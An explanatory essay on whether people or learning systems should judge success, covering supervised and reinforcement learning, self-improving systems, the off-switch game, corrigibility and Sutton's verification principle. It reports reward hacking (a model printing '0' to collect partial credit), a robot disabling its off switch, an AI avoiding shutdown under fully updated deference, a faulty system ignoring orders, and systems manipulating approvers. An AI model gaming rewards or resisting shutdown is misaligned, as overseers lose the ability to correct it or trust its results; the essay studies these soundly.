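# Who should judge whether a learning system has succeeded: people or the system itself

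## How success is determined in supervised, reinforcement and self-improving systems

A machine learning system consists of a model, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure that changes those numbers until the model does better at some task. The procedure needs a training signal to guide these changes, which can be a correct answer, a score, or a preference between two outputs. In supervised learning, people supply correct answers for the model to match. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, and each attempt receives a single numerical score called the reward. A self-improving system produces some or all of the data, scores or modifications used in its next round of changes.

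Researchers disagree about how much of the judging should stay with people, and much of the disagreement stems from how these systems work. A small programming task shows the differences. Suppose a company's database lists some customers twice, because a clerk typed "Jon Smith" one year and "Jonathan Smith" the next, with the same email address both times. A language model, a system that generates text and program code piece by piece, must write a function that returns the list of records without the duplicates. Two records with one email address may belong to one person whose name was spelled two ways or to a couple who share an account. Someone has to decide which reading counts as correct, because programming skill cannot settle it.

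### Supervised learning

In the supervised version, a programmer writes a correct function, the reference program, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

loss = −log p(reference)

where p(reference) is the probability that the model currently gives to the reference program and log is the natural logarithm. If p is 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At p = 0.9 it falls to 0.11, and at p = 1 it reaches zero. A language model writes in tokens (words or fragments of words), so p is a product of many token probabilities and the loss is a sum with one term per token. A function of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.98, has a total probability of about 0.13 and a loss of about 2.02. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, points out that this is the same loss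 that developers use in pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. The main difference is that the procedure leaves out the tokens of the request, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions.

This calculation doesn't run the program. Suppose the reference function sorts the records and compares neighbours, while the model is more likely to generate an equally correct function that keeps a list of the email addresses already seen. The second function's correctness doesn't lower the loss, which stays high until the model shifts towards the first. Success here means resemblance to one acceptable answer. The programmer's judgement is used only once, before the loss is calculated.

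Training also differs from use because the model always continues from the reference program's earlier lines, which are correct, during training, but from lines it wrote itself, including any mistakes, in use. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the weaknesses of imitation, along with a tendency to erode abilities the model already had.

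Even the simplest method can take its "correct answers" from a machine instead of a human programmer, leaving people only indirectly involved. According to Lambert, human-written datasets of as few as 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared, but large datasets written by other models now work best for most tasks. Tülu 3, a fully documented open training recipe, begins with about a million examples, most of them generated by stronger models.

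### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses only a score, with no reference program. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected reward, meaning the average reward over everything the policy might do. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many trials it learns to heat when the room is cold, without anyone showing it the right switch position.

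For the duplicate-removal task the situation is the request x, the action is a whole program y, and the policy is the language model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write the objective as

J = E[R(x, y)]

the expected value of the reward R over requests and over the programs that the model writes in response. Everything then depends on R. Suppose the programmer has prepared ten tests, each an input list with the output that it should produce, and a program passes nine. A pass-rate reward gives it 0.9. An all-or-nothing reward gives it 0, because the program is wrong.

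The choice of reward rule changes what training optimizes. Suppose 20% of a model's programs are fully correct, 50% pass nine of ten tests and 30% fail every test. The model's expected reward is 0.2 under the all-or-nothing rule and 0.65 under the pass-rate rule. If training turned every program that fails all the tests into one that passes nine, the expected pass-rate reward would rise to 0.92, but the share of fully correct programs would stay at 20%.

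The all-or-nothing rule also has a drawback. Common training methods sample a group of programs for the same request, score them, and compare each score with the group's average. When one program in four passes, it scores 0.75 above the average and the other three score 0.25 below, so the update favours the passing program. When all four fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the request. Li and colleagues tested partial credit as a remedy on small open models of roughly four to seven billion parameters, and it did not reliably help. In four pairings of model and training method, the chance that a single program passed every test was 0.3 points higher with partial credit in one pairing and between 0.1 and 2.2 points lower in the other three. When the models had sixteen tries per problem, partial credit did worse in all four pairings.

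Their explanation is that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A function that compares only email addresses might pass nine of the ten duplicate tests and still need a complete rewrite, while a sound function with one reversed comparison might fail all ten and need only a single keystroke to fix.

Tests work only where someone can write them. Whether the function is readable, or whether its comments would help the next programmer, calls for opinion, and for that developers train a reward model: a second model that predicts how people would score an output. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the procedure. Developers collect many requests, each with two answers, and ask human raters which answer they prefer. They then fit a model that gives each answer a score r, such that

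P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which treats each item as having a hidden strength and each human verdict as a noisy reading of it. If program A scores 2.0 and program B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 0.82. The loss is again a negative logarithm. If the rater did choose A, it is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the rater chose B, it is 1.70, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

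Only the difference between scores matters in this formula. Adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 0.82, so a reward-model score has no meaning by itself. The test reward does, because nine passes out of ten describes what the program did when it ran on ten particular inputs. The reward model's only input is the program's text, and its score reflects what raters tended to like in similar text.

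A reward model also lets designers use a limited amount of human judgement to score attempts that no person has rated. The reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose training method became the standard, was trained on about 33,000 requests for which people had compared answers. It then scored the attempts in the reinforcement stage without human raters. Lambert notes that in ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is a fixed part of the environment. With a reward model, the designer builds the reward, which gives more control over the result but also more room for error.

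Developers rarely train a model on only one signal. Tülu 3 trains first on its million examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and then on some 10,000 problems with checkable answers. A single model may therefore have learned first from reference programs, then from predicted opinion, and then from tests.

### Self-improving systems

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement by two properties: autonomy, meaning the process runs without continuing human annotation or correction, and continuity, meaning each round builds on the products of the last. The definition explicitly allows outside components such as test suites, reward models and stronger teacher models. A system that is self-improving in the sense that it runs the process itself may therefore still depend on a standard it did not make.

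The learner can take over parts of the work, such as scoring its own attempts. For example, a model can write sixteen functions for removing duplicates, run them on the same list, and reward those whose output agrees with the majority. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) classifies majority votes and measures of the model's confidence as intrinsic rewards because both come from the model alone.

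A learning system can also write its own tasks. Sick and colleagues gave a model only the names of broad subjects, such as "Abstract Algebra", and had it write questions with worked answers. They kept a question only if the model reached the same answer again without its earlier notes, and once more after rewording the question. They also discarded any question that the model already answered the same way on every try, because there was nothing more to learn from it. The model then trained towards the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself that could see the worked answers. A small Google model gained 10.2 points on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam.

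People still chose the subjects and wrote the examination that measured the gain. Sick and colleagues write that the methods leading up to theirs "relocated rather than removed" external supervision, which moved from reference solutions to answer keys, then to a stronger teacher model, and then to a solution that only the teacher sees.

Finally, the learner can propose changes to itself. An agent that writes database code might add a line to its own instructions ("list the unusual cases before writing the function"), run a set of benchmark problems with and without the new line, and keep whichever version does better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes systems that go further and rewrite their own program code. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of modified versions of itself and tests each one on coding benchmarks.

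Board games supplied the best-known success of this kind. In 2017 Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, with no human games to study. Its neural network takes a board position and returns two things: a probability for each move and a value v, its estimate of the final result. A search procedure plays out many continuations, using the network as a guide, and picks the move. Both sides play this way until the game ends. The rules then fix the outcome z at −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, and training adjusts the network to reduce

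(z − v)² − π·log p

plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The first part pulls the value estimate towards the real result. If the network rated a position at 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, and had the player won it would have been 0.16. The second part pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the probabilities π that the search arrived at.

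AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, and it lost none of the 100 games in a match between them. It lost eight of 100 games to Elmo, the champion shogi program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, treats the result as the first proof that one game-playing design could be both general and strong. The book adds that nobody had managed to write down good rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn them.

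AlphaZero generated every game it learned from and every estimate along the way, but it could not change what counted as a win. Its network could not stay overoptimistic for long because each game ended in a result determined by the rules. The customer database has no such rules. Its ten tests cover only ten cases, and they depend on a person's view of what a duplicate is. Chen and colleagues find the same dependence on an external standard in recent work with language models, where self-play does remarkably well if a program can check the answers, as in formal theorem proving.

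### Setting, applying and accepting

"Judging success" therefore covers three jobs. Setting means choosing the standard, such as deciding that a shared email address makes two records duplicates. Applying means scoring work against the standard, as when a computer runs the ten tests on a program. Accepting means deciding whether a changed system replaces the old one.

Accepting is easy to overlook because in most training every small update takes effect automatically, and developers choose later which version to keep. Lambert describes the usual practice, in which a team trains several versions with different settings and picks the one that does best on a set of held-out evaluations. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, automated that choice. After each round, the new player played the best player so far and replaced it only if it won by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero dropped this match and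 continually updated a single network, always using the latest version to generate games.

| System | Setting | Applying | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | People who write or choose the reference programs | The loss formula | Developers, with held-out evaluations |
| Reinforcement learning with tests | People who write the tests | A computer that runs them | Developers, with held-out evaluations |
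| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Developers who instruct the raters, and the raters themselves | The reward model | Developers, with held-out evaluations |
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go | The rules, at the end of each game | An automatic match |
| AlphaZero | The rules of each game | The rules, at the end of each game | No separate step: each update takes effect |
| Self-improving language model | People, or partly the system | The system, a verifier or a reward model | An automatic gate or a person |

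The last row is the least definite because designs differ so much. A system that writes its own tests for the duplicate task has begun to set the standard as well as apply it. If its tests treat every shared email address as a duplicate, the couple with one account will be counted as a duplicate, whether or not anyone at the company has noticed.

### From human in the loop to closed loop

Chen and colleagues sort self-improving systems along two axes. The first is what the system improves, which can be its behaviour in use, its policy through training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. The second is "Who validates the improvement?", which has three levels. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, so an engineer reads every new version of the duplicate-removal function before it goes into use. With a human on the loop, the signal is automatic, and people audit outcomes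 and control deployment. Tests might score thousands of programs overnight, while the engineer inspects a sample and approves the release. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. These are engineering terms, and "oversight" has separate meanings in law.

The scale covers how a standard is applied and how changes are accepted. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it takes the objective as given and does not measure whether the current standard is still the right one. A system's place on the scale therefore does not show who set its goal. AlphaZero trained in a closed loop, with no person reviewing games or updates, yet it could not change any part of its standard. Conversely, an engineer could approve every change to the database code based on scores from tests that the model wrote, which would put a human in the loop but leave much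 of the standard to the model.

The survey also distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which changes both the system and the criteria by which it counts as better, with no fixed external evaluator. Chen and colleagues class nearly all the work they cover as bounded, mostly with a human on the loop. They see the greatest safety concern in closed loops that also modify their own evaluators, where the system sets the criteria, applies them and accepts the results.

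### Proxies and reward hacking

People want a clean customer database, but training uses a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for that goal. The proxy may be the probability of a reference program, the number of tests passed, a predicted preference, or agreement among sixteen attempts. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without achieving the goal.

*Agnostics* (2025) describes training language models to program in less common languages. In one case, the researchers gave a small model a reward of 1 for a program that passed all tests and a consolation reward of 0.2 for one that gave a wrong answer but finished without crashing. During training, the model's consolation rewards increased faster than its full rewards. It began writing that it would give a "draft", then outputting a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". When only full passes were counted,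 it scored well below a related model from the same project.

This is unsurprising given the rewards. If a serious attempt at a problem succeeds one time in ten and otherwise crashes, its expected reward is 0.1, while printing "0" earns 0.2 every time. The designers meant the partial credit as encouragement, but on problems this hard it rewarded giving up twice as much as trying. In the database task, the equivalent would be a function that returns the customer list unchanged, which never crashes but removes no duplicates.

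Reward models fail in less obvious ways. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that raise the score because of quirks in the reward model's training. The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. This slows the problem by limiting how far the model can change to exploit such quirks. In one experiment Lambert reports, researchers split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained a language model against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

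Lambert distinguishes this over-optimisation from the more familiar problem of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. The difference matters when fixing the database function. If the model has only memorised the answers to ten tests, ten new tests will reveal the problem. But if the tests were all written on the assumption that a shared email address means one person, a function that deletes one partner's record whenever a couple shares an address will pass a thousand more tests like them.

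## The case for human judgement

The case for human judgement contains two separate arguments. The argument from knowledge is that what people want is recorded only in their own choices, complaints and corrections, so a system must keep learning it from them. For example, the clerk who answers the company's phone may know that two customers with one email address are husband and wife, even if the author of the tests for duplicate records never thought of couples. The argument from authority is that even a system that predicted people's wants perfectly would have no standing to decide what counts as success for them. A more accurate system would at least partly answer the first argument, but not the second.

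### From Wiener to Russell

The argument from knowledge goes back at least to the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with programs that played checkers. They used records of past games to adjust the weight they gave to features such as pieces gained, so that the weights fitted the games that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, they could beat the people who had programmed them.

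The rules of checkers define a win, but nothing comparable defines success in war or business. Wiener expected that learning machines would one day help to launch weapons, and that they would have to learn from war games because fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for victory in the war game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country itself. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles he can't sell before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

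The factory owner could have switched the machine off at any time, but he did not know that he should. Wiener compares this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no sense of where the limbs are, so the patient falls over. Wiener concludes that when a machine works too fast for people to intervene, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

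Wiener's remedy therefore requires people to get the purpose right before the machine starts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, doubts that they can. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people define an objective and the machine does the rest. That works in chess, but he sees very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly in the real world. The right medical treatment, for example, depends on the preferences of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, and nobody knows these before the case arises. The same problem affects the database, because each repair to the rule covers only the cases that somebody has thought of. If the programmer changes the rule to "same email address and similar first name", the function will keep most couples' records separate but merge those of a father and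 son who are both called John Smith.

Russell proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of evidence about them. The uncertainty matters only if the machine can get more evidence. Suppose merging two records is worth +10 to the company if they belong to one person and −10 if they belong to two, and there is a 60% chance that they belong to one. Merging is worth +2 on average, so a system that can learn nothing more should merge them. If the system can ask someone who knows, merging without asking gives up the value of the answer.

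### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, calculates what such an answer is worth. In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act without asking, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for a person to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to produce as much value as possible for the person, but only the person knows how much the action is worth.

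A version with two outcomes keeps the arithmetic simple. The action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, so acting without asking has an expected value of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

A person who never errs stops every bad action and turns its −10 into 0, so deferring is worth 10p. A person who errs at rate e blocks some good actions and lets some bad ones through, and deferring is then worth

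10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

Deferring beats acting when 10p − 10e is greater than 20p − 10, which simplifies to e < 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the rate at which the system would go wrong by acting alone, the person should decide only if the person errs less often than the system. (When p is below one half, the best alternative to deferring is switching off, and the condition becomes e < p.)

| Chance that the action is good (p) | Value of acting | Value of deferring, person never errs | Value of deferring, person errs 10% of the time | Deferring beats acting if e is below |
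|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0.05 |

The same reviewer, wrong one time in ten, adds 3 points per decision in the first row and loses half a point in the second. Of a hundred proposed merges at p = 0.6, 40 are bad. The reviewer stops 36 of these, saving 360 points, and wrongly blocks 6 of the 60 good ones, losing 60. At p = 0.95 only five are bad. The reviewer stops 4.5 of these on average, saving 45 points, but wrongly blocks 9.5 of the 95 good ones, losing 95. Review adds less as the system becomes more reliable, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more good decisions to block wrongly. It also adds less when the reviewer is less reliable.

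This threshold assumes that a bad action loses as many points as a good one gains. If a wrong merge loses 100 points because the company cannot recover the deleted record, acting alone at p = 0.95 is worth 4.5 points, while deferring to the same reviewer is worth 8.05. Human approval can therefore be worthwhile even when the person errs more often than the machine, provided the errors it prevents are much more harmful than those it introduces.

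Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work with a continuous range of values, and their imperfect person errs less when more is at stake. The robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead, E[π′] is the average rate at which that chance rises with the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss to expect if the overruling were as random as a lightning strike. The first term is the gain from the link between the person's decision and the action's value, and it shrinks as the robot's doubt shrinks. A robot with no doubt left has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of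 a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

Later work has kept the main result while questioning some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and calls the patterns used in the original typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

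Making the robot permanently unsure of itself does not solve the problem. In the original paper's calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the system has learned enough

A system that learns from people needs them less as it learns. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and then acts on the estimate. If the second robot's model of the person is right and the person sometimes gives bad orders, the second robot does better. Its obedience also falls over time, until it follows only the orders that are best.

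This leads to an objection known as fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) identifies it as the reply of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's group at Berkeley. Once a system has learned all it can about human preferences by watching people, it learns nothing new from an order to stop and has no reason to obey. A system that foresees this stage has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can act on its better knowledge later. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the worry with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell recommends, but only about which colour people prefer.

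Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. In their game the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective, and they note that with other sources the robot might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Their paper also contains a partial reply. Even a robot that knew a person's preferences exactly could lack a fact the person has, and so choose something the person knows to be disastrous. The clerk, for example, knows that two customers are married, a fact that even a perfect account of what the company wants from its database would not include.

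The loss of deference is harmful only if the system learns a wrong answer, because it then stops deferring just when people need it to. The dispute is therefore about whether designers can give a system a starting range of possible preferences that includes the true ones.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can make a system ignore a person's orders. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the formal version of Russell's proposal. In the paper's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In one system out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the −50 appears as +54. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because even its lowest estimate for that action, 2,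 is more than 1. In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which subtracts 2.5 from the average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

An off switch does not help if the system treats the order to stop as one more piece of evidence. The faulty system rates the risky action as certainly better, so it carries on. If the designers instead hard-code shutdown, the person can order the safe action and then switch off any system that disobeys. This yields a value of 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth, an average of 0.9. Even then, a faulty system will bypass the point where the switch works if it finds a way. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module, so that it still works when the system's whole model of human values is wrong. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a preference-learning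 system will shut down when it should if four strict conditions hold, including that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily.

Milli and colleagues found a similar danger in simulations where each action had ten features that the person might care about. When the robot's model left out some of these features, it obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the blindly obedient one. They suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have followed the order based on its own estimate of what the person wants, formed from that order alone. With a sound model, it should almost always have followed the order. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying.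 They advise building robots that can eventually judge when to follow orders, and erring on the side of obedience until the models are better.

### Inconsistent, divided and manipulable people

These results all treat the person as a source of evidence about a definite set of preferences, but real people may approve a merge on Monday and reject an identical one on Tuesday. Russell's side replies that a system can allow for such noise, much as a reward model does, and simulations by Milli and colleagues support this when the noise is simple. One method they tested, which picks the preferences that make the observed orders most likely, chose the same actions even when its estimate of how often the person erred was wrong. But it assumed that people err at random around their true preferences, and Milli and colleagues accept that people don't really behave this way. If a company's staff always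 approve merges faster on Friday afternoons, somebody has to decide whether they are being careless or really prefer to get home sooner.

People also disagree with one another. The marketing team may want one record per household, to save postage, while the billing team needs one per customer. Watching both teams for longer would reveal more about the disagreement but wouldn't settle it. Russell lists this among the open problems of his approach, along with how to compare the strength of different people's preferences and what to do about malicious ones. Disagreement is a serious problem for the argument from knowledge, because "what the company wants" may not yet exist for a system to learn. It comes closer to supporting the argument from authority, because if no fact settles the matter, someone has to decide, and the teams have to accept that person's right to do so.

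Manipulation is a harder problem to answer. Russell argues that software designed to maximise clicks on social media posts learns to change users so that their clicking becomes more predictable. A system that learns from approval could do the same to the people who approve its work, which would make their approval poor evidence that the work was good. Russell says that designers must ensure that systems have no incentive to make human preferences easier to satisfy, and he considers this problem unsolved. The argument from authority at least explains why such approval is flawed, since a signature obtained by deception does not normally count as consent, but it provides no method for detecting the deception.

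### The argument from authority

According to the argument from authority, a machine does not gain the right to judge success by accurately predicting what people would call success. In the same way, even a perfect election forecast does not put anyone in office, because the winner's right to govern comes from the votes. Russell states a version of this argument when he writes that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. He adds that a robot, unlike a human employee, has no interests of its own. If a machine did have interests, his claim would need further defence.

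*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument in more detail. It defines an anchor as any point where outside information or a human-authorised standard enters an autonomous system. The principal is the person or institution with the authority to set or revise the system's goal, sometimes on behalf of others, called the beneficiaries. The paper also argues that a system's internal record cannot always show whether the system has kept to its goal, but a machine could sometimes supply the missing information. On authority, the paper argues that machines can take over validated checking and execution, while setting and revising goals stays with the principal.

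The claim depends on a distinction between clarifying a goal and changing it. Suppose a database agent asks whether a shared email address is enough to make two records duplicates. The answer clarifies a goal the company already has. If the agent instead proposes keeping one record per household, it is proposing a different goal. The agent may be right that this would make every department happier, and its forecast may be better than the manager's. On this view, the manager still has to authorise the change, because the right to make it comes from the company's rules about who decides rather than from skill at forecasting.

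A Canadian tribunal ruled on a related question in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. Li and colleagues take the case to mean that an institution answers for any standard its system states, and so must specify who may set and revise those standards. The ruling leaves open whether a machine could hold authority under different rules.

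The anchor paper's thesis is also narrower than its title suggests. It covers only systems that serve human purposes, and it defines the goal as whatever the principal stipulates. Those premises almost directly imply that only the principal can revise the goal, so the paper offers little to a reader who doubts them. Li and colleagues say society has to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate. A company could properly authorise a rule under which couples lose one of their two records, without giving the couples any say. Even if the argument shows that a machine has no right to set the standard, it doesn't show that the people who now set it have a good claim to do so.

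### If machines become the better judges

If a machine's judgement is right 99% of the time and the decisions matter equally, a reviewer who errs twice in a hundred decisions makes the results worse. The argument from knowledge then no longer supports asking a person to approve each action, except where a mistake would be unusually serious. It still supports asking people for evidence, because the 99% measures how often the machine agrees with what the company wants, and the only way to establish it is to compare the machine's decisions with the considered verdicts of people at the company. What they want also changes, perhaps after a new privacy law or a merger, so last year's figure may not hold this year. The company therefore needs to keep consulting them, but it may be enough for them to review a regular sample of decisions, without a veto over every one.

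The argument from authority still holds, because it never depended on who was more accurate. But at p = 0.95, deferring to a person who is wrong one time in ten loses half a point per decision, and anyone who insists on human authority has to believe that letting people decide is worth that loss. Few would accept it for routine merges, where the company has already chosen the standard and the machine only applies it. The case for human authority is much stronger when the decision changes the standard itself, such as what the database is for or whose interests it should serve. Li and colleagues make roughly the same distinction, and have AI analyse and advise when people set goals.

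But a system that only advises can end up in charge. Wiener warned in 1960 that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and gave the example of clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. A manager who cannot follow the reasons for a system's proposed changes may approve every one, despite having the formal right to refuse. Li and colleagues therefore require that whoever signs off has enough evidence and time, and the power to stop the system. Otherwise, they warn, that person may take the blame for decisions he or she did not control.

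## The case for letting the system judge itself

A person who approves changes to a learning system without understanding them does little to improve them. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued since 2001 that the system should find its own mistakes. On a modest reading, he means that the system should apply the standard of success without a person's help. On a bolder reading, the system should also set that standard. AlphaZero fits only the modest reading, because it scored its own games under rules it could not change. Sutton gives strong reasons for letting a system do the scoring, but much less support for letting it choose what counts as success.

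### The verification principle

Sutton (2001) wrote that AI researchers had neglected the essential objective of their field, which was to give systems responsibility for their own decisions and organisation. He said they admired complex programs that worked mainly because the designers had some insight into a particular problem. He accepted that this might be good engineering, but objected that a program that depends on manual tuning cannot grow beyond what a few programmers can keep in mind.

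Three days later Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, turned the complaint into a principle: a system can build up and keep knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". The argument has four steps:

1. A capable system needs a great deal of knowledge, and some of it will be wrong.
2. Either people or the system must find and correct the errors.
3. People can monitor and understand only so much.
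4. A system that depends on people to find its errors therefore cannot grow past that limit and stay reliable.

The third step needs the most defence, because a company can always hire more people. Sutton's evidence is the history of chess programs. Many early ones contained rules for what kind of move to make in each kind of position. As programmers added rules, the rules interacted unexpectedly, and the programs became brittle and needed constant repair. If any two rules might interact, ten rules have 45 pairs to check and a thousand rules have 499,500. Programs that searched through possible moves soon replaced the rule-based ones.

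Large language models are hard to reconcile with this principle. Sutton predicted in 2001 that nobody would build very large knowledge systems while people had to correct them, yet these models hold far more knowledge than any person could monitor. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), he answers that developers made sure the knowledge was correct during training and then froze it. This is a fair point about maintaining knowledge, since a frozen model cannot detect that a fact has gone out of date, but it is weaker on creating knowledge. Patel, interviewing Sutton in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), objected that a model in training does predict the next word and learn from its errors. Sutton replied that the next word is only what the model ought to say, whereas real knowledge predicts what the world will do in response. Even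 so, the models have learned a great deal from text they could not check against the world.

In an essay of 14 November, Sutton (2001) separates grounded knowledge, which connects to a system's senses and actions, from knowledge that the system can verify. A robot may recognise doorways through its camera and still be unable to detect that it has failed to get through one. A chair detector that depends on people to say which objects are chairs cannot detect its own mistakes either. But if the robot can try to sit and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct its recogniser of "sittable things" without help. The customer database could have a similar check. If two different people phone about one merged account, the merge was probably wrong.

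In this example, somebody has to decide that sitting is the right test before the robot can run it, and Sutton does not discuss that choice. The test gives the robot a slightly different concept of a chair from the one people use, because a low wall passes and a doll's-house chair fails.

### Deep Blue and TD-Gammon

Sutton mainly contrasts two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched through the possible continuations of each move, and so checked its choice of move for itself. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it used a scoring function that people had tuned to rate the positions where its search stopped. Deep Blue never assessed that function. If the function overrated some kind of position, the program would keep playing towards such positions until a person noticed.

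TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, improved its own scoring function by temporal-difference learning. In the simplest form of this method, the program compares its estimate for one position, V(s), with its estimate for the next, V(s′), and adjusts the earlier one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the program gives itself a 0.50 chance of winning and, one move later, a 0.70 chance. With α at 0.1, it raises the first estimate to 0.52. After the last move the real result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, takes the place of V(s′). Over many games, corrections spread back from the final positions to earlier ones, and nobody has to tell the program which positions are good.

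Sutton also wanted systems to check their predictions about the effects of actions. Programmers can specify what every chess move does, but not whether Leslie will be in her office when he brings her a bagel. These predictions, like choosing moves and scoring positions, concern how to reach a goal. TD-Gammon learned which positions tend to win, while the rules of backgammon defined winning. The 2001 essays therefore support the modest reading and take the goal as given.

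### Rewards from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton apply the argument to language models. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an agent's action is good without seeing its consequences. For example, a doctor might rate a health assistant's advice without learning whether the patient recovered. They argue that such ratings usually limit how well the agent can perform, because it cannot discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate.

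An agent trained on human ratings is limited by what its raters can recognise as good, and the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models shows why more training does not raise that limit. Suppose an unusual exercise plan works better than the standard one, but four in five experts prefer the standard plan on paper. An accurate reward model will score the standard plan about 1.39 points higher, since sigmoid(1.39) is 0.8. More ratings from the same experts will only make that estimate more precise, and more training will make the agent recommend the worse plan more reliably. The limit may still be well above what the raters could have thought of themselves.

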